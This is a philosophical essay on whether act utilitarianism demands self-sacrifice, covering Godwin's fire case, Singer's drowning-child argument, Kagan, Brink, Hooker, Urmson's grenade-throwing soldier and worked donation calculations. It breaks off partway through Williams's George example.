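# Utilitarianism and Self-Sacrifice: Why the Theory Seems to Demand It and Why Many Reject That Conclusion

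## What utilitarianism asks, and what counts as self-sacrifice

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which people ought to promote everyone's overall welfare as far as they can. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed its classical form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and they understood welfare as pleasure and freedom from pain. Later utilitarians have disagreed with them about what welfare is, among other things. The version discussed here is act utilitarianism, the view that one must always do the available act that produces the greatest total welfare.

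A person's own welfare is only one part of the total that act utilitarianism tells her to maximize. If other people would gain more from her money than she would lose by giving it up, the theory implies that she must give it up. The same reasoning applies to her time, her health and, in the extreme case, her life. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, but many others find it so hard to believe that they treat it as proof that the theory is false.

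### The argument in four premises

In *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell list four principles that all utilitarian theories share: consequentialism (what one ought to do depends only on the value of outcomes), welfarism (the value of an outcome depends only on welfare), impartiality (a given amount of welfare is worth the same whoever has it) and aggregation (the benefits and losses of different people are added together). Combined with the usual requirement to bring about the best outcome and one fact about the world, these principles give an argument for self-sacrifice by the agent (the person who has to act).

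1. One must do the act, among those available, that has the best outcome.
2. Outcomes rank by the sum of everyone's welfare.
3. The agent's own welfare has the same weight in that sum as anyone else's.
4. Some sacrifice open to the agent benefits others more than it costs the agent.

So the agent may not simply keep what she has. She must make that sacrifice, or do something better still.

Premise 1 is stronger than it looks, because it makes every act except the best one wrong. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell imagine Sophie, who can save nobody, save 999 people at great sacrifice to herself, or save 1,000 people at an even greater sacrifice. If saving the 1,000 is best, premise 1 makes both other choices wrong and does not distinguish between them, although saving 999 people is enormously better than saving nobody. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), used a looser formula, on which actions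 are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". Premise 2 combines the idea that equality, beauty and kept promises matter only through their effects on welfare with the idea that welfare can be added up across people, so that improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by the same amount. Premise 3 rules out both favouring oneself and counting oneself for less than other people.

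The first three premises together make up act utilitarianism, so an act utilitarian can escape the conclusion only by denying the fourth. Premise 4 is a claim about circumstances, and a person of any moral outlook could agree with it. Mill thought that all but about one person in a thousand rarely have the chance to do good on a large scale, and that the rest of the time they need attend only to the few people their acts affect. That is much harder to maintain when, as *The Demandingness Objection*, another chapter of the same textbook, says, the price of a meal out would buy several bednets, each of which protects two children from malaria for about two years.

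### The rule, and a case with numbers

Let B be the total benefit that a sacrifice brings to others and C the loss to the person who makes it. If total welfare would be W without the sacrifice, it would be W + B − C with it. By premises 2 and 3, the outcome with the sacrifice is better exactly when B is greater than C. So if her only options are to make the sacrifice or decline, by premise 1 she must make it when B is greater than C and must not when C is greater. If the two are equal, she may do either.

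If she has more than two options, she must choose the one where B exceeds C by the most. In an invented case, Ana has saved for a holiday and could give the money to a clinic instead. She could then also give away the money she lives on.

| What Ana gives | B | C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the holiday money | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All the holiday money | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| All of it, and her grocery money | 27 | 22 | 5 |

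Ana must give all the holiday money and keep the groceries. She would lose 4 units of welfare by giving the first half of the money, 6 by giving the second half, and a further 12 by giving up the groceries, while each step would bring other people 9. Tanyi describes this pattern in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, where the agent has to go on giving until further efforts would burden her as much as they would help others. The conclusion depends heavily on premise 3. If Ana could count her own welfare three times over, giving half the holiday money would be a loss of 12 against a benefit of 9, giving all of it would be a loss of 30 against 18, and she could go on holiday without doing wrong.

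The rule applies however large C is. A loss of 1,000 units for a benefit of 1,001 passes the test, just as Ana's does, and Tanyi cites Douglas Portmore's observation that utilitarianism would require people to give up even their lives for a net gain of a single unit. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, likewise says that there is no limit to the sacrifices morality can require, but adds that the agent's own well-being counts too. A sacrifice that takes more from the agent than it gives to others is therefore wrong on this theory, however generous her motive.

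Nobody knows B and C in advance, so most utilitarians use expected values, which weight each possible result by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives comes to 100 expected lives, which is better than a 50% chance of saving 150, which comes to 75. Utilitarians don't usually recommend doing this calculation before every purchase. They offer the rule as a test of which acts are right and expect people to rely mostly on habits and rules of thumb. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares this to a golfer who plays a shot without computing the forces on the ball. This makes the theory easier to live with, though Ana's holiday money still does more good at the clinic.

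Some of Mill's opponents held that noble people learn to do without happiness, and that renunciation is the beginning of all virtue. Mill agreed that giving up one's own happiness can be noble but thought it had to serve some end, and asked whether the hero or martyr would make the sacrifice if he believed it would do nobody else any good. Mill considered a sacrifice "wasted" if it adds nothing to the sum of happiness, and thought a man who makes one anyway deserves no more admiration than an ascetic on his pillar. He required the agent to be "as strictly impartial as a disinterested and benevolent spectator" between his own happiness and other people's.

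Still, Mill called the readiness to make such a sacrifice the highest virtue to be found in man, so long as the world stays in its present imperfect state. He thought that only bad arrangements make one person's complete loss the best way to serve others. He expected poverty and disease to shrink as those arrangements improved, so in effect he predicted that premise 4 would be true less and less often.

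### When an act is a self-sacrifice

If C is a loss to the person who bears it, what counts as self-sacrifice depends largely on what makes someone worse off. In 1980 the philosopher Mark Overvold proposed three conditions for self-sacrifice, which Mariqueo-Russell (2023) sets out in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*. The agent must expect the act to reduce her welfare, do it voluntarily, and have an alternative that she correctly predicts would be better for her.

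The comparison, then, is between the agent's whole life and the life she could have had, not the life she had before. Someone who gets out of a bad investment at the smallest available loss ends up poorer but has sacrificed nothing. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, considers a donor who would feel so guilty about keeping her money that she would be worse off. On his view she makes no literal sacrifice, although she may still deserve praise. People also use the word more loosely, for instance of a child who misses the pleasures of an ordinary childhood to become a gymnast and whose life goes better for it. The rule about B and C needs the stricter sense, because C is the agent's net loss.

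Overvold argued that one version of a popular theory of welfare makes informed, voluntary self-sacrifice impossible. The theory holds that welfare consists in getting what one wants, and in the version he attacked, the best life for a person is the one she would most want if she knew all the relevant facts. Someone who makes a sacrifice knowingly and willingly is doing what she most wants to do, all things considered, and better information would not change her mind. The theory therefore counts the life she chooses as the best one for her, which means she has given up nothing. Overvold's example was a father who gives up his life so that his four sons can go to an expensive college. The father obviously seems to lose by this, yet the theory implies that he has done the best thing for himself.

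If that were right, C would be zero or less for every informed person who freely did what utilitarianism requires, so the complaint that the theory demands too much of these people would fail by definition. Richard Brandt, who had defended the desire theory, came to accept Overvold's criticism, and Amartya Sen had already made a similar charge of "definitional egoism". Overvold proposed counting only desires that are about oneself. Heathwood thinks this excludes too much, since a parent's wish that her children do well surely has some bearing on how well her own life goes.

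Heathwood's reply excludes no desires but changes how the theory ranks lives. The theory Overvold criticizes ranks whole lives by which one the person prefers now. Heathwood instead ranks lives by how far each would satisfy or frustrate all the desires the person would have during it. By that measure, the father's longer life is much better for him. He would have felt guilty from time to time about the college fees, but he would have recovered and gone on to a long life in which he got many things he wanted. So he prefers the shorter life even though it is worse for him.

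Heathwood thinks someone could prefer a life that she knows would satisfy fewer of her desires. In his example, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two futures. In one, she lives in luxury and enjoys it, while everyone else is miserable and she no longer minds. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she no longer cares that they do. She knows the first would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the second because she is kind.

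Short sacrifices are harder to account for. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night but helps at a soup kitchen instead, because she thinks it is right. If her choice shows that she wanted the soup kitchen more, it may look as if she had the better evening there. Heathwood answers that how good the missed evening would have been for her depends on the desires she would have had while dancing, which may well have been stronger. If they would not have been, and she would have spent the night wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is not clear that she lost anything.

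Mariqueo-Russell accepts most of this but finds it incomplete. Someone who gives up a sunny day in the park to hand out leaflets about air pollution can feel, as she does it, that she is going against what she most wants. His explanation is that desires do not always move people in proportion to their strength, so she can act on a weaker desire to help despite a stronger desire for the park. That seems true to experience. But Heathwood's reply is enough for the large and lasting losses that the dispute about utilitarianism mostly concerns, and the puzzle arises only for desire theories. If welfare is pleasure, C is the pleasure the agent gives up, however willingly.

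### Required, optional and supererogatory acts

An act is required if it would be wrong not to do it, and optional if one may either do it or not. Many people believe that some acts are good to do but not required. Philosophers call these acts supererogatory, from a Latin word for paying out more than one owes. For example, a soldier who gives his life to save his comrades does something magnificent, but nobody would have blamed him for not doing it. The idea has a long Catholic history, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), secular discussion of it began only in 1958, when J. O. Urmson argued that the usual division of acts into obligatory, permitted and prohibited had no place for saints and heroes.

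Act utilitarianism requires the act with the best outcome and forbids any act with a worse one. It leaves a choice only between acts that tie for best, so no act can go beyond duty. A utilitarian can challenge those who think heroic acts do: if the heroic act really is better, and there is more reason to do it than anything else, how can it be all right not to do it? Defenders of supererogation reply that "ought" has two uses. "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" is a recommendation, while "you ought to attend the next faculty meeting" may state a duty, and the fact that an act would be best may support only the first kind of "ought". This reply shows that the challenge is not decisive, but it does not explain why helping others should so often be recommended and so seldom required.

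Ordinary moral opinion departs from the rule about B and C by accepting options and constraints. An option, or prerogative, is a permission not to do what would be best overall. A constraint is a ban on some ways of treating people, such as killing them, even when breaking it would do more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* illustrates the difference with the judgements that it is not wrong to refuse to give up one's life to save two other people, and that it is wrong to kill one person to save two. In *Précis of The limits of morality*, Kagan (1991) describes his book as an attack on both beliefs.

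Someone who wants to resist the demand for sacrifice needs options, because constraints alone don't remove it. A theory with only constraints would forbid Ana to rob a neighbour for the clinic's sake, but it would still oblige her to give up the holiday. Most people also think options allow a person to give up more than others gain. If Ana handed over her groceries to do a friend a small kindness, act utilitarianism would count that as wrong, but few of her friends would, though they might call it foolish or touching.

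### How a reductio works

The most common argument from self-sacrifice against utilitarianism is a reductio, which rejects a theory because it implies something one cannot accept. Tanyi sets out a version with three premises. Consequentialism makes a certain demand; the demand is wrongful, meaning that it calls for sacrifices people are not morally required to make; and we have reason to reject any theory that makes wrongful demands. The conclusion is that we have reason to reject consequentialism.

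If the four premises are all true, the conclusion is true, so if the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. Rejecting the conclusion does not show which one, and it could even be premise 4. A utilitarian might argue that people who give too much burn out and end up doing less good, so the sacrifices that pass the test are smaller than they first appear. *The Demandingness Objection* makes this point but concedes that most people could still be doing more.

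Anyone who faces a reductio can give up a premise or accept the conclusion. Tanyi, following Tim Mulgan, calls the corresponding replies denial and extremism. Deniers argue that the theory, or some improved version of it, doesn't make the demand. Extremists agree that it does but dispute that the demand is wrongful, often by looking for a reason to distrust the intuition against it, such as a failure to imagine vividly what people who go without help are going through. Accepting the conclusion, which philosophers call biting the bullet, involves no logical mistake, because the entailment that lets a critic reject a premise by rejecting the conclusion also lets a utilitarian accept the conclusion by accepting the premises.

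Whether to accept the argument's conclusion or reject a premise depends on which claims one is surer of. Someone who is surer that nobody has to give up her life for a net gain of one unit than she is of any of the first three premises has good reason to reject one of those premises. Peter Singer and Kagan trust their arguments more than this intuition, while Bernard Williams and Susan Wolf, among others, have thought that such a demanding morality leaves too little room for a person's own life.

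## The case that the sacrifice is required

### Godwin's fire

The English political philosopher William Godwin accepted an extreme form of the demand for self-sacrifice in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). He imagined a fire in the palace of Archbishop Fénelon, with time to rescue only Fénelon or his chambermaid. Godwin thought the rescuer should choose Fénelon. He supposed that the archbishop had just conceived *Telemachus*, a book that would cure thousands of readers of errors and vices that made them unhappy, and that those readers would go on to improve other people's lives. If he had been the chambermaid himself, Godwin wrote, he ought to have chosen to die, and to do otherwise "would have been a breach of justice". The servant is a valet in some editions, as Lamb notes in *The Foundations of Godwinian Impartiality*, but the argument is the same.

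Godwin then asked whether the answer changes when the life at stake is one's own or a relative's. He wrote, "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'", the best-known line of the chapter, which Anarchy Archives' *Of Justice* reprints in the valet version. He thought there was none. If it is better that Fénelon survives when a stranger chooses, it is still better when the servant or the servant's brother chooses. A person might think she owes more to a parent or benefactor than to an archbishop. Godwin answered that a benefactor deserves esteem for having helped a human being, whichever human being it was. Two people who each rank their own benefactor above the other's can't both be right.

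Godwin applied the same reasoning to money. He thought that owners hold their property in trust and may not spend a shilling of it on a whim. A neighbour who needs ten pounds that someone else can spare has as complete a right to it as a creditor would, unless the money could do more good elsewhere. Godwin concluded that nobody can do anyone a favour, only what is right, which leaves no room for good acts that go beyond duty.

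Some readers found this horrifying. *The Adventures of William Godwin* records that critics called him a monster, and that De Quincey's words were "ghoul, or bloodless vampire". An act utilitarian can reject part of what repelled them. Godwin gave two reasons for saving Fénelon: the good the book would do, and the archbishop's greater worth as a being than his servant. Lamb argues that only the first is clearly utilitarian. An act utilitarian gives the chambermaid's happiness the same weight as the archbishop's, so only the book's benefit to readers favors saving him. If there were no book and the two lives were otherwise equal, she could save herself without doing wrong.

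Godwin later wrote more warmly about family affection, and some scholars think he gave up the argument, but Lamb disagrees. In an 1801 reply to his critics, Godwin still held that love for a parent or child must not intrude on "an important and paramount public good". Singer, Cannold and Kuhse (1995), in *William Godwin and the defence of impartialist ethics*, concluded that modern philosophers have added little to what Godwin and his critics had worked out.

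### Sidgwick on duty and self-interest

Godwin thought justice settled what the chambermaid should do. Henry Sidgwick agreed with him about what morality requires but was less sure that refusing is unreasonable. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he called utilitarianism "more rigid than Common Sense" in demanding that people sacrifice their private interests. He thought that people in any tolerable society are generally happier for doing their duty, because the law, public opinion and conscience all make wrongdoing unpleasant. But he could not show that this always holds, and it seemed less likely the more closely he examined those pressures. It is even less certain for utilitarians, because when their principle departs from accepted morality, public opinion pushes them away from what they take to be their duty. For example, a man who gives his savings to strangers while his relatives go without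 can expect more reproach than praise.

Sidgwick called the resulting problem the dualism of practical reason, and it is one of the main topics of Skelton's *Sidgwick's Ethics* (2025). It is reasonable to aim at one's own greatest happiness and also reasonable to aim at everyone's. Sidgwick could find no argument showing that either aim should override the other, so reason gives no single answer when they conflict. The conflict would vanish if a just God ensured that doing one's duty was always best for oneself in the end, but Sidgwick did not claim to know that this was so. At the end of *Methods of Ethics* he remarked only that the natural sciences may also rest on propositions that people accept because they are strongly disposed to and can't do without them. That would make it harder to dismiss a similar assumption in ethics.

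Sidgwick's dualism leaves the moral demand unchanged. On his view the chambermaid ought morally to give way to Fénelon, though she need not be irrational if she saves herself. Some utilitarians might use this gap between morality and rationality to make the theory easier to accept. *Is Utilitarianism Too Demanding?*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism: A Guide for the Perplexed*, considers the suggestion that morality asks for great sacrifices but that prudence or friendship sometimes overrides it. The chapter objects that it is hard to see what a person ought to do all things considered, if not what she morally ought to do. The suggestion also seems to concede a great deal to the critics, since Godwin did not have in mind a moral requirement that people may set aside when the sacrifice is too great.

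### Singer's argument

Godwin and Sidgwick argued as utilitarians. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he wrote while refugees from the war in Bangladesh were starving, reaches a similar conclusion from premises that most people who reject utilitarianism would find hard to deny.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
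3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving money, and what they would otherwise buy is not of comparable importance.

It follows that they ought to give. Premise 2 is the strong version of Singer's principle. The moderate version requires people to prevent something bad only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Both versions require people to prevent harm, not to maximize welfare, so someone who believes in rights, or thinks it is wrong to break a promise even for a good result, can accept them without contradiction.

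Singer supported the principle with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a child's death. Levov (2026), in *Getting Good*, recalls a real case that Singer has discussed. In Wigan in 2007, two officers hesitated to go into a pond after a ten-year-old boy who had slipped under while trying to save his sister. Their superior said they had acted correctly, but the boy's stepfather could not understand why they had stayed on the bank, and Levov saw something obviously shameful in it. When Levov first heard the pond argument, though, he wondered why he should send money to someone on the other side of the world with whom he had no connection.

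Singer replied that distance may make people less likely to help, but it does not make the child's death less bad or give them less reason to prevent it. He also denied that it matters how many others could help. Suppose the refugees would have enough if everyone in Britain with money to spare gave £5. A person could then stop at £5 only if everyone else did give. When most people give nothing, a second £5 still prevents suffering, just as a person on a crowded bank must still go in after the child if nobody else will.

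The strong version has much the same stopping point as act utilitarianism, where a further gift would cause as much suffering as it relieved. Singer thought this would leave people nearly as poor as the refugees. He believed the strong version was correct but offered the moderate one to readers who could not accept it. Levov quotes his prediction that if people acted on even the moderate version, "our lives, our society, and our world would be fundamentally changed".

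How much less the moderate version demands than the strong one depends on whether people apply it to each gift or to their giving as a whole. *Is Utilitarianism Too Demanding?* points out that someone who gives the pound she would spend on a bar of chocolate to an unusually effective charity, and reasons the same way about each later pound, ends up very poor. No single pound is morally significant, so if the principle applies to each gift separately, the moderate version demands nearly as much as the strong one. If it applies to everything she gives over a year or a lifetime, she can stop when giving more would mean losing something that matters. The second reading seems the natural one for a version meant to be moderate. The chapter also observes that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem, since any plausible theory will hold that, other things being equal, saving a child from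 illness is better than eating chocolate.

### An earner who gives as much as she can

The sacrifice that the strong version requires depends on how much good a gift does. GiveWell is an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. As of September 2025, its *Our Top Charities* put the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500 in the four programmes GiveWell recommended. A net that protects children from malaria costs about $6, but most children who get one would have survived without it, so it takes many nets to save one life.

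Suppose Ruth, an accountant, takes home $60,000 a year and can save a child's life for $4,500, giving the child 50 more good years. Suppose also that each time she halves her spending for a year, she loses the equivalent of a fifth of a good year. (Economists often assume that each halving reduces a person's welfare by the same amount.) If she spends $30,000 and donates the other $30,000, she loses a fifth of a good year, and the donation saves between six and seven children, who gain more than 300 good years between them.

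When Ruth spends *s* dollars a year, giving up one more dollar costs her about 0.2 / (*s* × ln 2) good years and brings other people 50 / 4,500, so her loss equals their gain when *s* is about $26. Nobody can live on that, much less work as an accountant, so the point at which she must stop giving depends instead on her earnings. Suppose that she can do her job properly on $24,000 a year, but that on less she has to live far from the office, falls ill more often and loses work.

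| Ruth spends on herself | She earns | She gives | Lives saved in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 | 0 |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | 4.4 |
| $24,000 | $60,000 | $36,000 | 8.0 |
| $20,000 | $57,000 | $37,000 | 8.2 |
| $15,000 | $42,000 | $27,000 | 6.0 |

Of these choices, act utilitarianism requires her to live on $20,000. If she lives on $20,000 rather than $24,000, she loses the equivalent of about three weeks of good life, and others gain about 11 years. But if she cut her spending to $15,000, she would lose more in pay than she saved and have less to give away. She should stop roughly where cutting another dollar from her living costs would lose her a dollar of earnings, because further cuts would leave both her and others worse off.

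The moderate version would let Ruth stop much sooner. She might give up her holidays and a newer car, keep $40,000, and decide that giving more would mean losing something important. She would still be giving a third of her income and saving more than four lives a year.

These figures are rough. GiveWell (2017) warns donors not to take its estimates literally, because they rest on limited data and on judgements such as how to compare a higher income with a life saved. In *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs*, GiveWell's chief executive put the cost of saving a life with vitamin A supplements between $1,000 and $8,500, depending on the place. GiveWell once found errors that had made another organisation's published estimate wrong by a factor of about 100. An error of that size would raise Ruth's stopping point from $26 to about $2,600, which is still far less than she needs to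 keep her job. Even if she could save no lives and could only hand out cash, each dollar would relieve far more hardship than it caused her, because the recipients GiveWell uses for its benchmark live on about $2.15 a day. To escape the conclusion, Ruth needs an argument about what she owes people, because more accurate figures won't be enough.

### Unger's cases and Kagan's challenge

Many people feel that the passer-by at the pond must help but that Ruth may keep her money. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), the philosopher Peter Unger argued that this difference in feeling doesn't reflect any morally important difference. In one of his cases, the owner of a restored old Mercedes meets a man on a country road who will lose his leg unless he gets to hospital. The man cut himself while trespassing, and his blood would do more than $5,000 of damage to the leather seats. The owner drives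 away. In another case, someone receives a letter from UNICEF, correctly believes that $100 would save more than thirty children from dying soon, and throws the letter away.

Most people condemn the driver much more harshly than the person who throws away the letter. Yet helping would have cost the driver fifty times as much money and saved a leg rather than thirty lives, and the injured man was partly to blame for his injury. Unger argued that people judge the cases differently because the injured man's need is conspicuous and the children's is not. People also tend to think of distant poverty as a problem so large that no gift makes a real difference, though its size doesn't reduce what a gift does for the children it reaches.

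The driver and the passer-by lose fairly little, so one could still say that we are only required to make rescues that involve little sacrifice. Unger responds with the case of Bob, who has put most of his retirement savings into a rare Bugatti that he can't insure. A runaway train is heading for a child, and Bob can divert it only by sending it into the car. Most people think Bob does something terrible if he lets the child die, although saving the child would have meant losing his financial security. Bob's emergency still differs from Ruth's situation because it happens only once, while Ruth will be able to save another life every few weeks for as long as she works. Defenders of options can say that the duty to rescue has some limit over a lifetime. They would then have to say where that limit lies, and Bob's case suggests that it is well above what most people give.

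In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan defended act consequentialism, which is broader than utilitarianism because it leaves open whether anything besides welfare is good. He asked for a justification of options themselves, meaning moral permissions to do less good than one could. He thought even an evening at the cinema was wrong when the money and time could do more good elsewhere.

Kagan addressed the moderate, someone with ordinary moral views. The moderate agrees that one must save a drowning child when it means only getting one's shoes wet, so she accepts that another person's need can be a strong enough reason to create a duty. That reason remains when the rescue requires a greater sacrifice, so the moderate must explain why it no longer creates a duty. The obvious explanation is the sacrifice itself. But if the sacrifice outweighs the child's need, there is more reason not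 to attempt the rescue, and anyone who does makes a mistake, whereas the moderate wants to call the rescuer a hero. If the sacrifice doesn't outweigh the need, there is more reason to attempt the rescue, and the moderate has not yet explained why one may refuse.

A moderate therefore has to show that the loss a person would suffer by helping excuses them from helping without making it a mistake to help. Kagan examined the attempts to show this and concluded that they all fail. He thought one of them, Samuel Scheffler's, would also permit people to harm others to avoid a loss. A moderate can answer that some reasons justify an act without requiring it, much as a person may insist on repayment of a debt or let it go. That position is coherent and seems to me to match how people think about their own lives. But the analogy with debts doesn't explain why a loss to the agent is a reason of that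 sort, which is what Kagan wanted to know.

### Brink's defence and Hooker's reply

David Brink defended act utilitarianism by arguing that it asks for less than its critics suppose. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), he held an objective account of welfare, on which a person's good depends heavily on realizing certain capacities, for example through worthwhile projects and friendships. The benefit to her does not depend only on how much she enjoys or wants these things. On this account, helping others can be part of a good life for the helper, which makes C smaller. Close relationships and personal projects are also such large parts of welfare that destroying them will seldom be the best way to promote it. Brink added the familiar utilitarian point that people need not calculate before every decision.

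In *Brink, Kagan, Utilitarianism and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), Brad Hooker replied to both Kagan and Brink and argued that Brink's defence fails. An objective account of welfare doesn't help Ruth much. A child who dies of malaria loses every project and friendship she would have had, while Ruth loses restaurant meals and a larger flat, which matter less to her welfare on Brink's account than they would if welfare were just pleasure. Ruth wouldn't reduce the demand by no longer calculating, just as Ana didn't.

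In reply to Kagan, Hooker defended rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. He argued that it is considerably less demanding than act utilitarianism and more plausible. Kagan and Brink both accept that we test a moral theory partly by how well it fits considered moral judgements, so Hooker could reasonably ask them to compare the two theories on that basis. But his reply doesn't make act utilitarianism less demanding. Hooker and Kagan agree, against Brink, that act utilitarianism requires very large sacrifices, but they disagree about whether that counts against it.

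### Zell Kravinsky

Zell Kravinsky, an American property investor, took this demand literally. He gave nearly all of his fortune of about $45 million to charity, mostly for health, keeping his family's modest house and enough for their ordinary expenses. In 2003 he gave a kidney to a stranger. He estimated his risk of dying from the operation at about 1 in 4,000, and said refusing would have meant valuing his life at 4,000 times the stranger's.

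Singer held up Zell Kravinsky, who donated a kidney to a stranger, as an example of how much a person can give. Kravinsky's wife objected to the operation. In Ian Parker's 2004 *New Yorker* profile, Kravinsky doubted that two children should die so that one of his own could live. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson told Parker that a father who cares no more about his own children's lives than about anyone else's is a defective parent, whether or not his attitude maximizes utility. Godwin would have disagreed. But many people who admire Kravinsky's gifts see her point, and utilitarians should take some notice of it, because others may be less willing to follow the most generous people if they seem to neglect their families.

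### What the theory recommends in ordinary life

Utilitarians usually add that extreme sacrifice is rarely the best thing a person can do. *Is Utilitarianism Too Demanding?* gives three reasons.

One is burnout. According to the chapter, people overlook it because they consider one gift at a time, when they are choosing between plans that stretch over years. Suppose Ruth gives $36,000 a year, comes to hate her life and stops after five years. She has given $180,000, enough to save 40 people. If she gives $15,000 a year for 35 years, she gives $525,000 and saves about 117. Because she can keep up the smaller gifts for longer, the theory would probably require her to give less each year than the table suggests, though $15,000 is still a quarter of her pay.

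People can also do more by acting together. The chapter's example is a campaign to persuade a government to cancel poor countries' debts, which might achieve more than giving most of one's salary to charity. Such campaigns need people with time, friends and a reputation for good sense, and someone who has ruined herself has less of each. People can change what they care about, too. Someone who joins a local group and learns about the people it helps may come to count their welfare among her own deepest projects. She still gives up time and comfort, but C shrinks because giving is now part of what she wants.

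Act utilitarians can also soften their judgement of those who fall short. In another of the chapter's cases, someone has saved one child from a burning building and could go back for a second, but would suffer third-degree burns. According to the theory, she does wrong if she stays outside. But blame is a judgement of the person rather than the act, and the more she would have had to sacrifice to do the right thing, the less she deserves blame for not doing it. The same could apply to the chambermaid. The theory remains just as demanding, because she still ought to have gone back for the second child.

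In ordinary circumstances, act utilitarianism does not tell people to die for others. A person's death ends everything she would have done for other people. It also ends her own future happiness, which counts as much as anyone else's, whatever she earns, and it leaves her family and friends with a grief that may never go away. Ordinary life hardly ever presents a choice in which only someone's death would help, and the theory favours any way of helping that leaves her alive. People are also bad at judging whether their death would help others. Someone in despair may be convinced that others would be better off without her, but despair distorts that judgement and she is almost certainly wrong. On utilitarian grounds she ought to distrust the thought and let other people help her.

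Godwin thought that in ordinary circumstances a person must not neglect the means of his own existence for the general good, because he is himself part of the whole. A person can nearly always do more good in twenty years than in one, so he should usually keep his body and mind in the best condition he can. Lamb notes that Godwin doubted whether suicide could ever benefit society. Godwin thought justice would require someone to accept death only in an "extraordinary case", and he meant his example of the fire to be such a case.

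Critics accept most of this but say that it reaches the right answer only by luck. *Is Utilitarianism Too Demanding?* presents a version of this complaint as a conversation between a utilitarian and a friend, who objects that he will value her only so long as doing so promotes overall well-being. The utilitarian compares himself to a tennis player who desperately wants to win and has learned that he plays better if he loves the game for its own sake. The player's love of the game is real, though he would have given it up if it had made him lose.

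That answer may be good enough for friendship, but it is less convincing for the chambermaid. On an ordinary day, act utilitarianism lets her live because her life does more good than her death would. On the day of the fire, her death would do more good, so the theory requires her to die for a reason unrelated to anything she has done. The critics think her life was hers to keep on both days, and that this, rather than the good her life does, is why she may live on an ordinary day.

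## The case that such a requirement refutes the theory

Critics who think the chambermaid may save herself object to act utilitarianism for different reasons. Some think her life is too much for morality to require. Others would object to the theory's reasoning even if it required only a shilling from her. People often conflate four objections, which come from J. O. Urmson, from Bernard Williams, from Susan Wolf, and from John Rawls and Robert Nozick. A reply that answers one may not answer the others.

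### Urmson's soldier

In *Saints and Heroes* (1958), Urmson imagined a squad of soldiers practising with live hand grenades. A grenade slips from one man's hand and rolls close to the others, and one of them throws himself on it and dies protecting the rest. Urmson thought it plain that this soldier would not have failed in his duty if he had stayed where he was, and that his comrades did not fail in theirs by not getting there first. The soldier did better than his comrades, but nobody could have told him beforehand that he ought to do it, and no officer could decently have punished him for holding back.

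Pybus (1982), in a reply also called *Saints and Heroes*, explains that, for Urmson, a hero goes beyond duty in the face of fear and a saint in the face of his own interests and inclinations, though either may find it effortless. A doctor who volunteers to work in a plague-ridden city is a saint in this sense. The soldier is invented, but people do comparable things. Annas (2015), in *Virtue and Heroism*, discusses him alongside the inhabitants of Le Chambon, a French town that sheltered fugitive Jews during the Occupation despite the severe risks.

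Suppose the blast would kill five men, and the soldier nearest to the grenade could get clear. If he covers it, B is five lives and C is one, so act utilitarianism requires him to cover it. It requires the same of anyone else who could reach the grenade in time, so if they all stand still, each of them has done wrong. A second man who jumped on top of the first would also do wrong, because his death would save nobody. If the soldier was going to die in the blast anyway, C is only a few seconds of life, and it is less obvious that he was free to refuse.

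Urmson could accept that the soldier's death led to the best outcome, and that his life counted the same as anyone else's. He rejected premise 1, that one must always do the act with the best outcome. He argued that we may demand that other people do their duties, such as keeping their promises and not attacking us, and may reproach them if they don't. The comrades had no such claim on the soldier's life. Urmson also thought that ordinary people must be able to fulfil their duties, because they are likely to lose respect for a code that most of them cannot keep.

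A utilitarian can use both of these reasons, since both concern the consequences of people making demands on each other. Urmson agreed, and believed that a suitably revised utilitarianism could account for saints and heroes more easily than its rivals could. His argument is therefore an objection to act utilitarianism but not to utilitarian theories in general.

Act utilitarians can keep their version of the theory by separating what is wrong from what anyone should say about it. Reproaching a soldier who froze in front of a grenade is itself an act with consequences, and it would do no good. On this view the comrades acted wrongly, and it would also be wrong to tell them so, which explains why the reproach seems outrageous. But Urmson claimed that the comrades had not failed in their duty, which is a stronger claim than that it would be unkind to mention it. If one of them asked years later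 whether he had done wrong, an act utilitarian would have to think that he had, whatever she told him, and most people would find that thought false as well as harsh.

Pybus denied that any acts are good beyond duty. She argued that the traditional classification can and should include what saints and heroes do. Her view has some support, because people who act heroically often say afterwards that they had no choice. Urmson knew this and held that the soldier could call his act a duty but nobody else could. That is a little uncomfortable, because a duty that binds one man ought to bind anyone in the same position. Still, someone who says he had no choice may only be describing how the moment felt, which is weak evidence of what his duty was.

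### George, Jim and integrity

Williams made his complaint in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the book in which J. J. C. Smart defended the theory. He used two main cases.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously.

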